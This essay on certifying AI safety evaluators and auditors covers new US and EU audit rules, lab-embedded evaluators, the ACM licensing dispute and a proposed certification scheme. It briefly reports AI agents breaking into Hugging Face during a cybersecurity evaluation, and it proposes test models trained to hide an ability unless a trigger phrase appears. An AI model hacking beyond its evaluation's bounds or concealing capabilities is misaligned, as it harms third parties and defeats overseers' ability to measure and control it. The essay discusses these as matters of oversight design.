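A degree requirement would exclude Yudkowsky and Olah, who have no degrees, and requiring a degree in AI safety would exclude almost everyone of their generation in the field. American ethics consultants faced a similar difficulty in 1998. AI safety avoids it because the field has no credential. Nobody has had to exempt Olah from a requirement, because researchers can read his papers and try to reproduce the results.

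Yudkowsky's record is harder for an outsider to assess. Much of his work consists of arguments about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and researchers still disagree about how well those arguments have held up. A reviewer's mark for him would probably depend on the reviewer's own view of them. Critics of the ethics portfolio feared the same problem in marking moral advice.

### Researchers and auditors

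Informal recognition works reasonably well when the people hiring belong to the field. It works much less well when a state official or a company's lawyer has to find a competent outside expert, and several new laws and agreements now require someone to do this.

These rules apply to auditors, not researchers. An AI auditor checks whether a company is doing what a law or its own policy requires, and signs a conclusion that other people will rely on. A researcher tries to find out something new, and none of the rules requires researchers to register. The same person may do both jobs, but being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

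Illinois has gone furthest, with an *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to hire an outside auditor every year. California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) has the state designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. In Europe, a code of practice gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's requirements for outside evaluators.

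| | What it covers | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audits of large developers, from January 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and fees may not depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Audits needed for compliance with state law, from January 2029 | The team must collectively have the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no auditing of one's own work, and a 12-month gap after a relevant job at the company |
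| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation, with criteria due by January 2028 | Staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise" | No operational or management dependence on the company, and no fees that depend on the result |
| EU code of practice | Evaluations of models that pose systemic risk | Relevant technical expertise, academic or professional | Evaluators must be independent of the company and external to it |

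None of these provisions requires a degree, a course or an examination, so they don't need an exemption for people who already evaluate AI models, and none includes one. A founder without a degree can qualify under any of them if the rest of the audit team is strong enough and whoever applies the rule accepts experience as evidence.

### How Illinois defines competence

Illinois considers whether an audit firm has experience hiring people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but it does not define that expertise. For now, mentors, grant-makers and employers will decide who has it, as they already do, so the state in effect relies on the field's informal system without having examined it. A firm could satisfy the wording by hiring two well-known researchers on short contracts, though a careful regulator might want to know what they did.

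Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist" and provides no licence, registry or board that could admit or discipline auditors. They co-founded an AI assurance company and would like such a profession to exist, but their description of the law is accurate. The developer chooses the auditor, and the statute's audit rules assign no state body to approve that choice in advance.

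They are less accurate about who the law rules out. The law forbids a financial interest, which a joint research project need not create, but they write that the one arrangement it forbids is a research relationship with an AI company, which many specialised evaluation groups have. The law does require the auditor's report to disclose conflicts of interest and list the people involved, so a reader could at least learn that the auditors had written papers with the company's staff.

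The pool of auditors will be small. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), advises developers to start looking early and warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence that the law demands. A team of both could fill these gaps, but its researchers would depend on an accounting firm's methods, and its accountants would have to trust technical judgements they could not check.

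### California's register and its exception for accountants

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by AB 1405 without registering. Registration is therefore a licence in the ordinary sense, but an unusually easy one to get. An applicant must send the state its contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, a list of any certifications it holds, an account of the procedures and standards it uses, and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The state charges a fee, issues a number and publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

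The main requirements, on competence and conflicts of interest, apply once an audit begins. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. This suits a field whose members cannot yet agree on an entrance test, because the state doesn't have to decide in advance who is good. But a bad auditor may do several audits before anyone complains, and the audited company has little reason to complain about an auditor who was too lenient.

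AB 1405 gives special treatment to licensed accountants, but not to the people who built AI evaluation. If accountants follow their own profession's rules, the law deems them to meet its requirements on competence, independence and the content of reports. If a licensed accountant breaks the law, the state refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy.

The accountants' own code also demands competence and due care, so an accountant who audited a model's safeguards without understanding them would be breaking it. But other accountants would judge whether he had broken it. Abbott's point that a profession's fortunes depend on its competitors fits this case well. Accountants already had a licence, a code of conduct and a disciplinary board that a legislature could refer to, while AI evaluators had nothing comparable.

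The rules on changing jobs matter a great deal in this field because people move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. AB 1405 bars an auditor from staffing an audit with anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

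### Safety experts as advisers to the state

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for verification organisations and to convene working groups to help. These groups must include "AI safety experts" and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not define "AI safety expert", and some of the best-known candidates work for organisations that may later apply for designation.

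The law also requires the agency to consult universities, consumer groups and existing auditors, and to publish the criteria. These safeguards are useful, but an organisation that helped write the criteria will know how to meet them, even though it has no exemption.

Developers don't have to use a designated organisation; the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the scheme as voluntary. An early draft gave developers a strong reason to take part, because if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. Demand for designation may therefore be weak, as it was for the ethics consultants' credential, which few hospitals asked for.

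### Europe's escape clause for scarce evaluators

The EU code is also voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, but a company that signs it must have qualified outsiders assess a model for systemic risk. This doesn't apply if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the company cannot secure an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

The second exception exists because there are few qualified evaluators. Because of it, raising the standard for evaluators could reduce how much evaluation is done. If a certification board approved only ten people in Europe, a company could more easily say that it had looked and found nobody available. A strict credential normally protects clients from incompetent practitioners, but here it could leave the public with no outside check on a model.

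The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also expects companies to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases. That favours evaluators who are active researchers, because the best way to test a model for deception may have appeared only a few months earlier. An evaluator who passed an examination in 2026 and read nothing afterwards would be of little use by 2028.

### The laboratories choose their evaluators

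AI companies have started to let outsiders in before these laws take effect. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", people from outside organisations who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

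Part of the case for embedding evaluators is that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, as Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, before tests of the finished model could have caught it. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

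Embedding also changes the skills an evaluator needs. Apollo points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. An excellent designer of model tests may be poor at interviewing a nervous engineer or noticing that a manager has left something out. The informal system mostly recognises skill in test design, because that work produces papers.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company. Anthropic had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

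According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
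- In the second they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- The third, which METR has, combines employee-like access with similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic said it would consider promoting SecureBio after seeing how the current review goes. This comes close to a credential based on past work, since an evaluator starts with limited trust and may gain a higher status that others can see after completing a review. But Anthropic, the company under review, decides on the promotion, so an evaluator who wants to reach the second tier has a reason to be agreeable in the first. Reuters reports that experts have raised the same worry about OpenAI, which also picks its own reviewers.

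Accenture's position shows how loosely a company can apply its own criteria. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with. Under the Illinois law, somebody would have to decide whether the partnership is a financial interest, but under a voluntary arrangement Anthropic can decide for itself.

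METR's independence isn't complete either. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted on the website of SB 813's sponsor. The investigators needed a powerful model to read the records, and they used one from the same family that had taken part in the attack. A non-profit would struggle to raise that much for each investigation, and credits for one job are a weaker tie than a continuing business partnership. But METR could not easily have done the work if OpenAI had refused to provide the credits.

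OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the widely read AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR thus holds a leading position at both companies, and Apollo at one, though neither has passed an external assessment of competence. Both have published a good deal of work that other researchers can criticise, which is better evidence of competence than many licensed professions require. But an equally capable new evaluation group can't easily build a comparable record, because the best evidence comes from access that the companies have so far given to organisations they already know.

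### A proposal to accredit auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most developed plan for replacing these private choices with a public standard. They want outside auditors to examine whole companies, not just models, with secure access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

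Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, to control who audits frontier AI. An endorsement might cover information security but not biological risks. This would meet Fiester's objection to the ethics portfolio, because clients could see which skills had been tested. The programme seems aimed mainly at organisations, since Brundage and colleagues suggest that those without enough expertise could subcontract or form consortia.

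Brundage and colleagues would put an "auditor of auditors" above the auditors, a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists and insurers to pay for independent, published studies of how good the audits are. If those studies worked, there would be a public record of which auditors had missed problems that later came to light.

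They go further than California on independence. They recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and an urgent search for ways of paying auditors without relying on the companies they audit. If an accreditation programme adopted all of this immediately, it might disqualify a fair number of the people who now know most about the work.

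The paper's summary of its recommendations does not specify how the first auditors would earn accreditation or who would be competent to assess them. Even with government approval, people who understand frontier models would have to write the standards, and officials would look for them at organisations like those that employ the paper's authors. Three of the 48 authors work at METR and two at Apollo, and both organisations would be among the obvious first applicants for accreditation.

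## Designing criteria for AI safety researchers without an exempt class

The most developed plan for accrediting AI auditors does not settle who would assess the first ones. It may also be too early to assess any auditors. American software engineers had the same debate about their own field in the late 1990s, when Texas decided to license them and one of their largest professional societies refused to help.

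### Texas and the Association for Computing Machinery

In June 1998 the Texas engineering board added software engineering to the specialties it would license. It asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what an examination should test. At first both agreed to help write one, according to ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM. But in May 1999 ACM's council declared licensing "premature" and said it would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had come too close to promoting licences.

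The council explained in Communications of the ACM that people would take a licence as an authoritative promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody knew enough to make that promise. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in the same publication, describes an ACM panel asking the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers. The board's representatives replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel's members agreed that no form of licensing then available could do that.

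Licensing also faced practical objections. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, written for Communications of the ACM by the chairs of a later ACM task force, reports that examiners typically took three years to update a licensing examination, while most states' licences lasted for life. Legal challenges from candidates had also pushed examiners into using only multiple-choice questions, which the chairs thought could not test skill in safety-critical work. Nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government, whose employees did not need a licence, so the exempt class would have been much larger than any group of founders.

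Not everyone in the profession agreed. Some members of the ACM panel hoped that licensing would help the field mature, and a contributor to Communications of the ACM argued that it had done so in other disciplines. In a letter to the same publication, a reader compared the association to a doctor who refuses to help treat an unknown disease. The comparison holds only if licensing works, which was in dispute.

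Texas licensed software engineers without a software examination. Its rules let any engineer with 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on the type of degree, skip the usual examinations in return for more endorsements and closer scrutiny. A member of the board's advisory committee reported in Communications of the ACM that the state had 44 licensed software engineers, apparently in 2002. He thought the waiver had helped licensing go smoothly, but he didn't say how many of the 44 had used it. The others must have passed an examination in another branch of engineering, so none of the 44 had passed one in software.

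Texas closed the experience-only route in 2006, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' article *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) did not offer a software engineering examination until 2013. It held the examination once a year and decided in February 2018 to drop it after the April 2019 sitting. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and 19 had registered for the next one, in April 2018. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering examination.

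These figures show that few people wanted the licence, but not that ACM was right about the state of knowledge. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination, and IEEE-USA notes that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. The examiners' director of exam services told NSPE that getting people to take an examination is hard if state boards don't regulate the work. A new board could avoid both problems by testing only relevant skills and offering the credential for work that somebody needs to hire a qualified person to do.

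### Whether AI safety is ready

In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) concludes from the software engineers' experience that licensing AI developers is unlikely to succeed. AI safety researchers have further reasons to delay licensing.

AI safety researchers have no agreed theory of what makes an advanced AI system safe. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations from the GPT-3 era, one anonymous interviewee suggests that senior people may have no more insight than juniors in a field without a shared framework. If that is right, it undermines the case for letting founders certify others as well as the case for exempting them. Researchers have since published a lot of experimental work, so the remark is probably less true now.

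Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI development with medicine more broadly. He argues that AI developers lack doctors' common aims, long history of professional norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal accountability. It is also hard to say what a good developer does, because developers can't reliably predict the effects of their choices. New laws have since added some accountability, but they haven't made the effects of developers' choices much easier to predict.

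An examination in testing AI models could also go out of date within months. If a testing method stays current for six months and a board updates its examination every three years, the examination will be out of date for two and a half of those years. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) recommends emphasising criteria of lasting value and revising the technical ones as the technology changes. For people who test models, the lasting criteria might include statistics, careful record-keeping and knowing what a negative result does not rule out.

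AI systems are also doing more of the research, and METR relied on one to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In an opinion paper, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) asks what a credential certifies when much of the work did not originate with its holder. A board that banned AI tools from its examination would test people on a way of working they no longer use. If it allowed the tools, it would test the person and the model together, and the result might not hold once the model changed.

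These are good reasons not to certify people as AI safety researchers in general. Certification would have to rest on some view of what good research is, and the field's leaders disagree about that. The reasons are less persuasive against certifying people for one well-defined job that a law already requires somebody to do.

### Why waiting will not avoid a criterion

Illinois will require audits from January 2028, so someone will have to decide who is competent to conduct them, whether or not the field is ready. BSA, a software trade group, complained that California's bill provided "few objective minimum qualifications" for verification organisations.

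Without a public test, a company's lawyers will probably look for well-known names. Founders would then qualify on reputation and become an exempt class even if no rule exempted them, while less famous evaluators would struggle to prove themselves.

ACM's experience also suggests that experts who stay out of the process leave the decision to others. The adviser to the Texas board had the impression that the board saw software engineering as a branch of electrical engineering until software specialists on its advisory committee changed its mind. ACM lost little by abstaining because the licence affected so few people. AI safety researchers would lose more, since developers in Illinois will have to hire auditors under whatever standard emerges.

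Even Hadley, who is pessimistic about certifying developers, thinks certifying or licensing AI auditors may help standardise expertise. The audit laws don't require individuals to be certified, though, and a board that couldn't devise a useful test would do better to say so than to issue certificates anyway.

### Certifying a task

A board could start with one certificate for running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. An evaluator has to choose realistic tasks, give the model the tools and prompts it needs to perform as well as it can, run enough attempts, and report how uncertain the results are.

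The board could test this with models whose abilities it already knows. It might train one model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, then give the candidate that model and another that lacks the ability. The candidate would have to work out which is which and explain how she knows. Markers wouldn't need a shared theory of AI safety to tell whether she was right. The board would also be less exposed to the disputes over subjective marking that led engineering examiners to adopt multiple choice.

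With a certificate this narrow, a client can't mistake a founder's general reputation for skill at the task. The ordinary engineering licence doesn't prevent that mistake, because in most states it carries only the title "Professional Engineer" and leaves holders to judge which work they are competent to do. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of the state's auditor-registration bill would have made auditors state which types of AI system they were qualified to audit.

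The main drawback of narrow certificates is that each attracts fewer candidates. If 200 people split evenly among eight certificates, each would have 25 candidates. The engineering examiners reviewed any examination that had fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. A board should therefore begin with certificates for one or two tasks that the audit laws make necessary.

Certified evaluators might also face more lawsuits. ACM's task force warned that licensing or certifying software engineers could expose them to malpractice claims, at a time when insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Lovén suggests credentials that would make holders strictly liable for AI-produced work they sign. Strict liability would give them a strong reason to check the work, but founders and small non-profits might decide that certification wasn't worth the risk.

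Some parts of the scheme resemble established practice, but their application to AI safety is inference. The table separates the two.

| Part of the scheme | Precedent | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a task | In aviation, a rating for a type of aircraft is separate from the pilot's certificate | Safety evaluation divides into tasks clearly enough to certify |
| Waive training, never assessment | Family practice's two routes to one examination | A practical test can be fair to both founders and graduates |
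| Give all certificates the same expiry date | Family practice put a seven-year limit on every certificate, including the first | The date should depend on the version of the assessment |
| Assess question writers later | The US accreditor bars people from sitting an examination soon after seeing its questions | Writers should have to pass a later version to get the certificate |
| Honour founders separately | Honorary degrees, which don't license anyone to practise | Founders will accept an honour in place of an exemption |
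| Seat outsiders on the board | Emergency medicine's board included directors from older specialties | Outsiders should have a majority |
| Accept rival approaches | Ethics examiners review questions that strong candidates get wrong | Evaluators from different schools should agree on each answer |
| Exclude assessors with ties to the applicant | Conflict-of-interest rules in the new AI audit laws | A small field can still find enough assessors |

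### Waiving training but not assessment

The board should admit anyone to the assessment, with or without a degree, a fellowship or a job at a well-known organisation. This would help founders as well as the people JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support describes in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* as capable but hard to assess because what they have learned doesn't fit on an application form.

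An eminent researcher might fail, and the fear of failing in public could keep others away. The board should therefore publish only the names of people who pass, along with the total number of failures, and let anyone try again. The drawback is that Cihon and colleagues report that certification schemes change behaviour more when failure has greater consequences. For the first few years, though, getting founders to take part is probably more important than making them fear failure.

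The assessment also has to be reasonably short. Cihon and colleagues warn that competent applicants may decline to take part if the process is too onerous. A two-day practical would probably be bearable, but a two-month one would mostly attract people without jobs.

### One expiry date

All certificates earned on one version of the assessment should expire on the same date, which the board announces before it certifies anyone. Suppose the first version opens in January 2028 and its certificates expire at the end of 2029. A founder who passed in the first week and a graduate who passed eighteen months later would then both have to take the second version.

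This would prevent early holders from keeping their certificates for life, the way American internists did. It also suits a field where methods date quickly, because a test based on the models of early 2028 is equally out of date in 2030 whether someone took it early or late.

The drawback is that all holders renew at the same time. If 60 holders each need ten hours of expert time, the board has to find 600 hours. With individual two-year certificates and evenly spread renewals, it would need about 75 hours a quarter. People who passed late would also get certificates that soon expired, so the board might have to stop admitting candidates to the old version six months before the expiry date.

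### Assessing the question writers

In this scheme, the people who write the first version of the exam can't take it, because they know the answers. Those who pass it write the second version, which the original writers take if they want the certificate. Founders who help set the standard then have no reason to claim an exemption as a reward for their work.

In the meantime, some of the best-known people in the field would be missing from the register during its first two years, when their reputation would help the credential most. The board could list them publicly as question writers, provided it didn't imply that they were certified. The scheme also requires many experts. If the field has 40 people who could do this work and 12 write each of two versions, only 16 are left to do everything else.

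The second group of writers may include former students of the first, who could be tempted to make the questions easy or stick to the methods their mentors taught them. Using models with known hidden abilities limits this risk, since a founder either finds the ability or misses it, but a writer could still choose an ability that the founder is likely to find.

### Honours, outsiders and rival approaches

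A field can recognise its founders separately from certification, with a medal, a named lecture or a history of their work, so that nobody has to treat the certificate as a judgement on a career. Senior ethics consultants had little use for an entry-level examination advertised as proof of their expertise. Some AI safety founders might still see an honour as a consolation prize. Others might use it to look certified, so it should not come with letters after the name or an entry in the board's register.

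The board could have nine members: four people who evaluate AI models, four from computer security, statistics and safety engineering, and one who represents the public. Founders could then advise on the standard without being able to vote themselves an exemption.

Outsiders can have their own interests. In Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This*, several ACM council members worry that bodies funded by engineers' fees saw software engineers as a growth market. Accountants could see AI audits the same way. The board should exclude people whose organisations would profit from its decisions, though that may rule out some of the outsiders who know most about auditing.

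The assessment must not favour one school of thought in AI safety research. The ethics consultants' examination could have a similar bias if its judges all came from one institution. For each question, the board should ask evaluators from at least two schools of thought to work out the answer separately, and drop the question if they disagree. Researchers who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can still be tested on the same task, such as looking for a hidden ability in a model.

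John Maxwell, another interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, proposes a tournament in which one team presents a safety proposal and another tries to break it. A board could similarly have each candidate defend her evaluation against a critic from a different school. But good judges would probably have to be senior, and their time is expensive. Some candidates might also excuse poor work by calling it a rival approach, so everyone should still have to get the practical right.

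Even then, the board can't avoid every dispute. Cihon and colleagues point out that certifiers sometimes have to take sides on what matters most. A board that starts with tests for hacking ability, for example, may annoy people who think deception is the more serious danger.

### Finding assessors for a founder

The board should not let assessors judge an applicant who has employed, funded or supervised them, or co-written with them. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 40 qualified assessors and a founder has such ties with 65 per cent of them. Then 26 have to stand aside, and the remaining 14 are enough for a panel of three. If she has ties with 95 per cent, only two remain, so the board has to bring in people from security, statistics or safety engineering.

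Even 14 eligible people could be barely enough. If one in three agrees to serve, the board can expect four or five acceptances. At that rate, it needs nine eligible people to expect a panel of three, so the founder can have ties with at most 31 of the 40, or 78 per cent.

Assessors from outside the field can judge much of the work. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who runs 20 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while one who runs 60 has a 5 per cent chance. A statistician who knows little about AI can therefore spot a founder who treated 20 failures as strong evidence that a model can't do the task. A security specialist can say whether the hacking tasks resemble real break-ins, and a safety engineer can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

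Outside assessors may not notice that a founder used an outdated way of prompting the model. If two insiders remain eligible and both accept, a panel of them and one outsider would be better than one made up entirely of outsiders. Recusal will sometimes exclude the board's most knowledgeable assessors, and it can leave the founder to be assessed by people who have publicly disagreed with her for years. She should be allowed to reject one proposed assessor without giving a reason, but not to choose the panel.

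### Three invented applicants

The first applicant is a self-taught founder who has published influential essays on AI risk for twenty years. The criteria ignore both her essays and her lack of a degree. If she has never run an evaluation, she will probably miss the hidden ability and fail. That would be the right result, even if her essays are why people started running evaluations.

She might do better on a certificate for reviewing safety arguments, the documents in which a company explains why it considers a model safe to release. The board could give her an argument with several planted errors and count how many she finds. It would have to choose errors of logic and evidence that both her supporters and her critics would recognise as errors.

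The second applicant runs safety at a large AI laboratory. A portfolio would overstate his skill, because his staff did much of the work in it, and a lot of it would be confidential. The board's own test avoids both problems. It might also show that, after six years of managing evaluators, he can no longer do the work. If he has employed or funded nearly everyone qualified to assess him, he will need a panel with outsiders.

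Passing the task would show that a researcher is competent, but not that he is independent. He still could not audit his own employer, however well he did. Clients might overlook this limit if the certificate called him an auditor, so it should name only the task he passed.

The third applicant finished a master's degree last year and has run evaluations on publicly available models. She has no famous colleagues, so finding assessors is easy. If she passes, she gets the same certificate as the founders, with the same expiry date. She probably gains the most from the certificate, because it shows employers who have never heard of her that she has done the task under test conditions.

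But she may never have had to tell a powerful company that its model failed. The board could ask candidates for experience of several real evaluations, but few newcomers can get the access they would need. The board would probably do better to leave experience to the audit firm. Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, a lead auditor has to sign the report and certify its results, and a sensible firm wouldn't give that job to someone a year out of university.

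### Where the scheme still fails

The board wouldn't know at first whether people who pass the test do better audits. Finding one ability that the board trained a model to hide may be much easier than finding several that nobody planned in a real model. The board could compare evaluators' findings with problems discovered later, but collecting enough cases might take many years, and by then the early versions of the test would be mostly obsolete.

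AI models may also learn to pass the practical. Before using each new version, the board should let current models try it without human help. If one succeeds, a pass is weak evidence of the candidate's ability, and the board will need to test something else, such as whether she notices when the model's analysis is wrong. Eventually, a person might not add much to any part of the task, in which case the board should stop certifying people for it.

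The certificate wouldn't cover most of the people whose work affects safety. Researchers inside AI companies could build and test models without it, just as most American software engineers could ignore licensing. Requiring them to hold the certificate would make it a licence to do research. Justifying that would take far better evidence than anyone has now, and the requirement could stop someone from working on an unpopular but correct idea.

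The scheme cannot make a founder apply. She might think the test is trivial or that certification is premature, as ACM did, or she might be worried about failing. She could go on publishing and advising, and her followers might stay away too. The board could invite her to criticise the test and then publish a reply, but if it gave her a certificate to win her support, it would create the exemption it had tried to avoid.

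A founder could also become exempt in practice if a developer hired her as an auditor because she is famous. The state could prevent this by requiring everyone who runs a particular kind of evaluation for an audit to pass an approved assessment. But if only a dozen people had passed, developers might struggle to get their audits done on time, and legislators would come under pressure to let the best-known evaluators work without passing.
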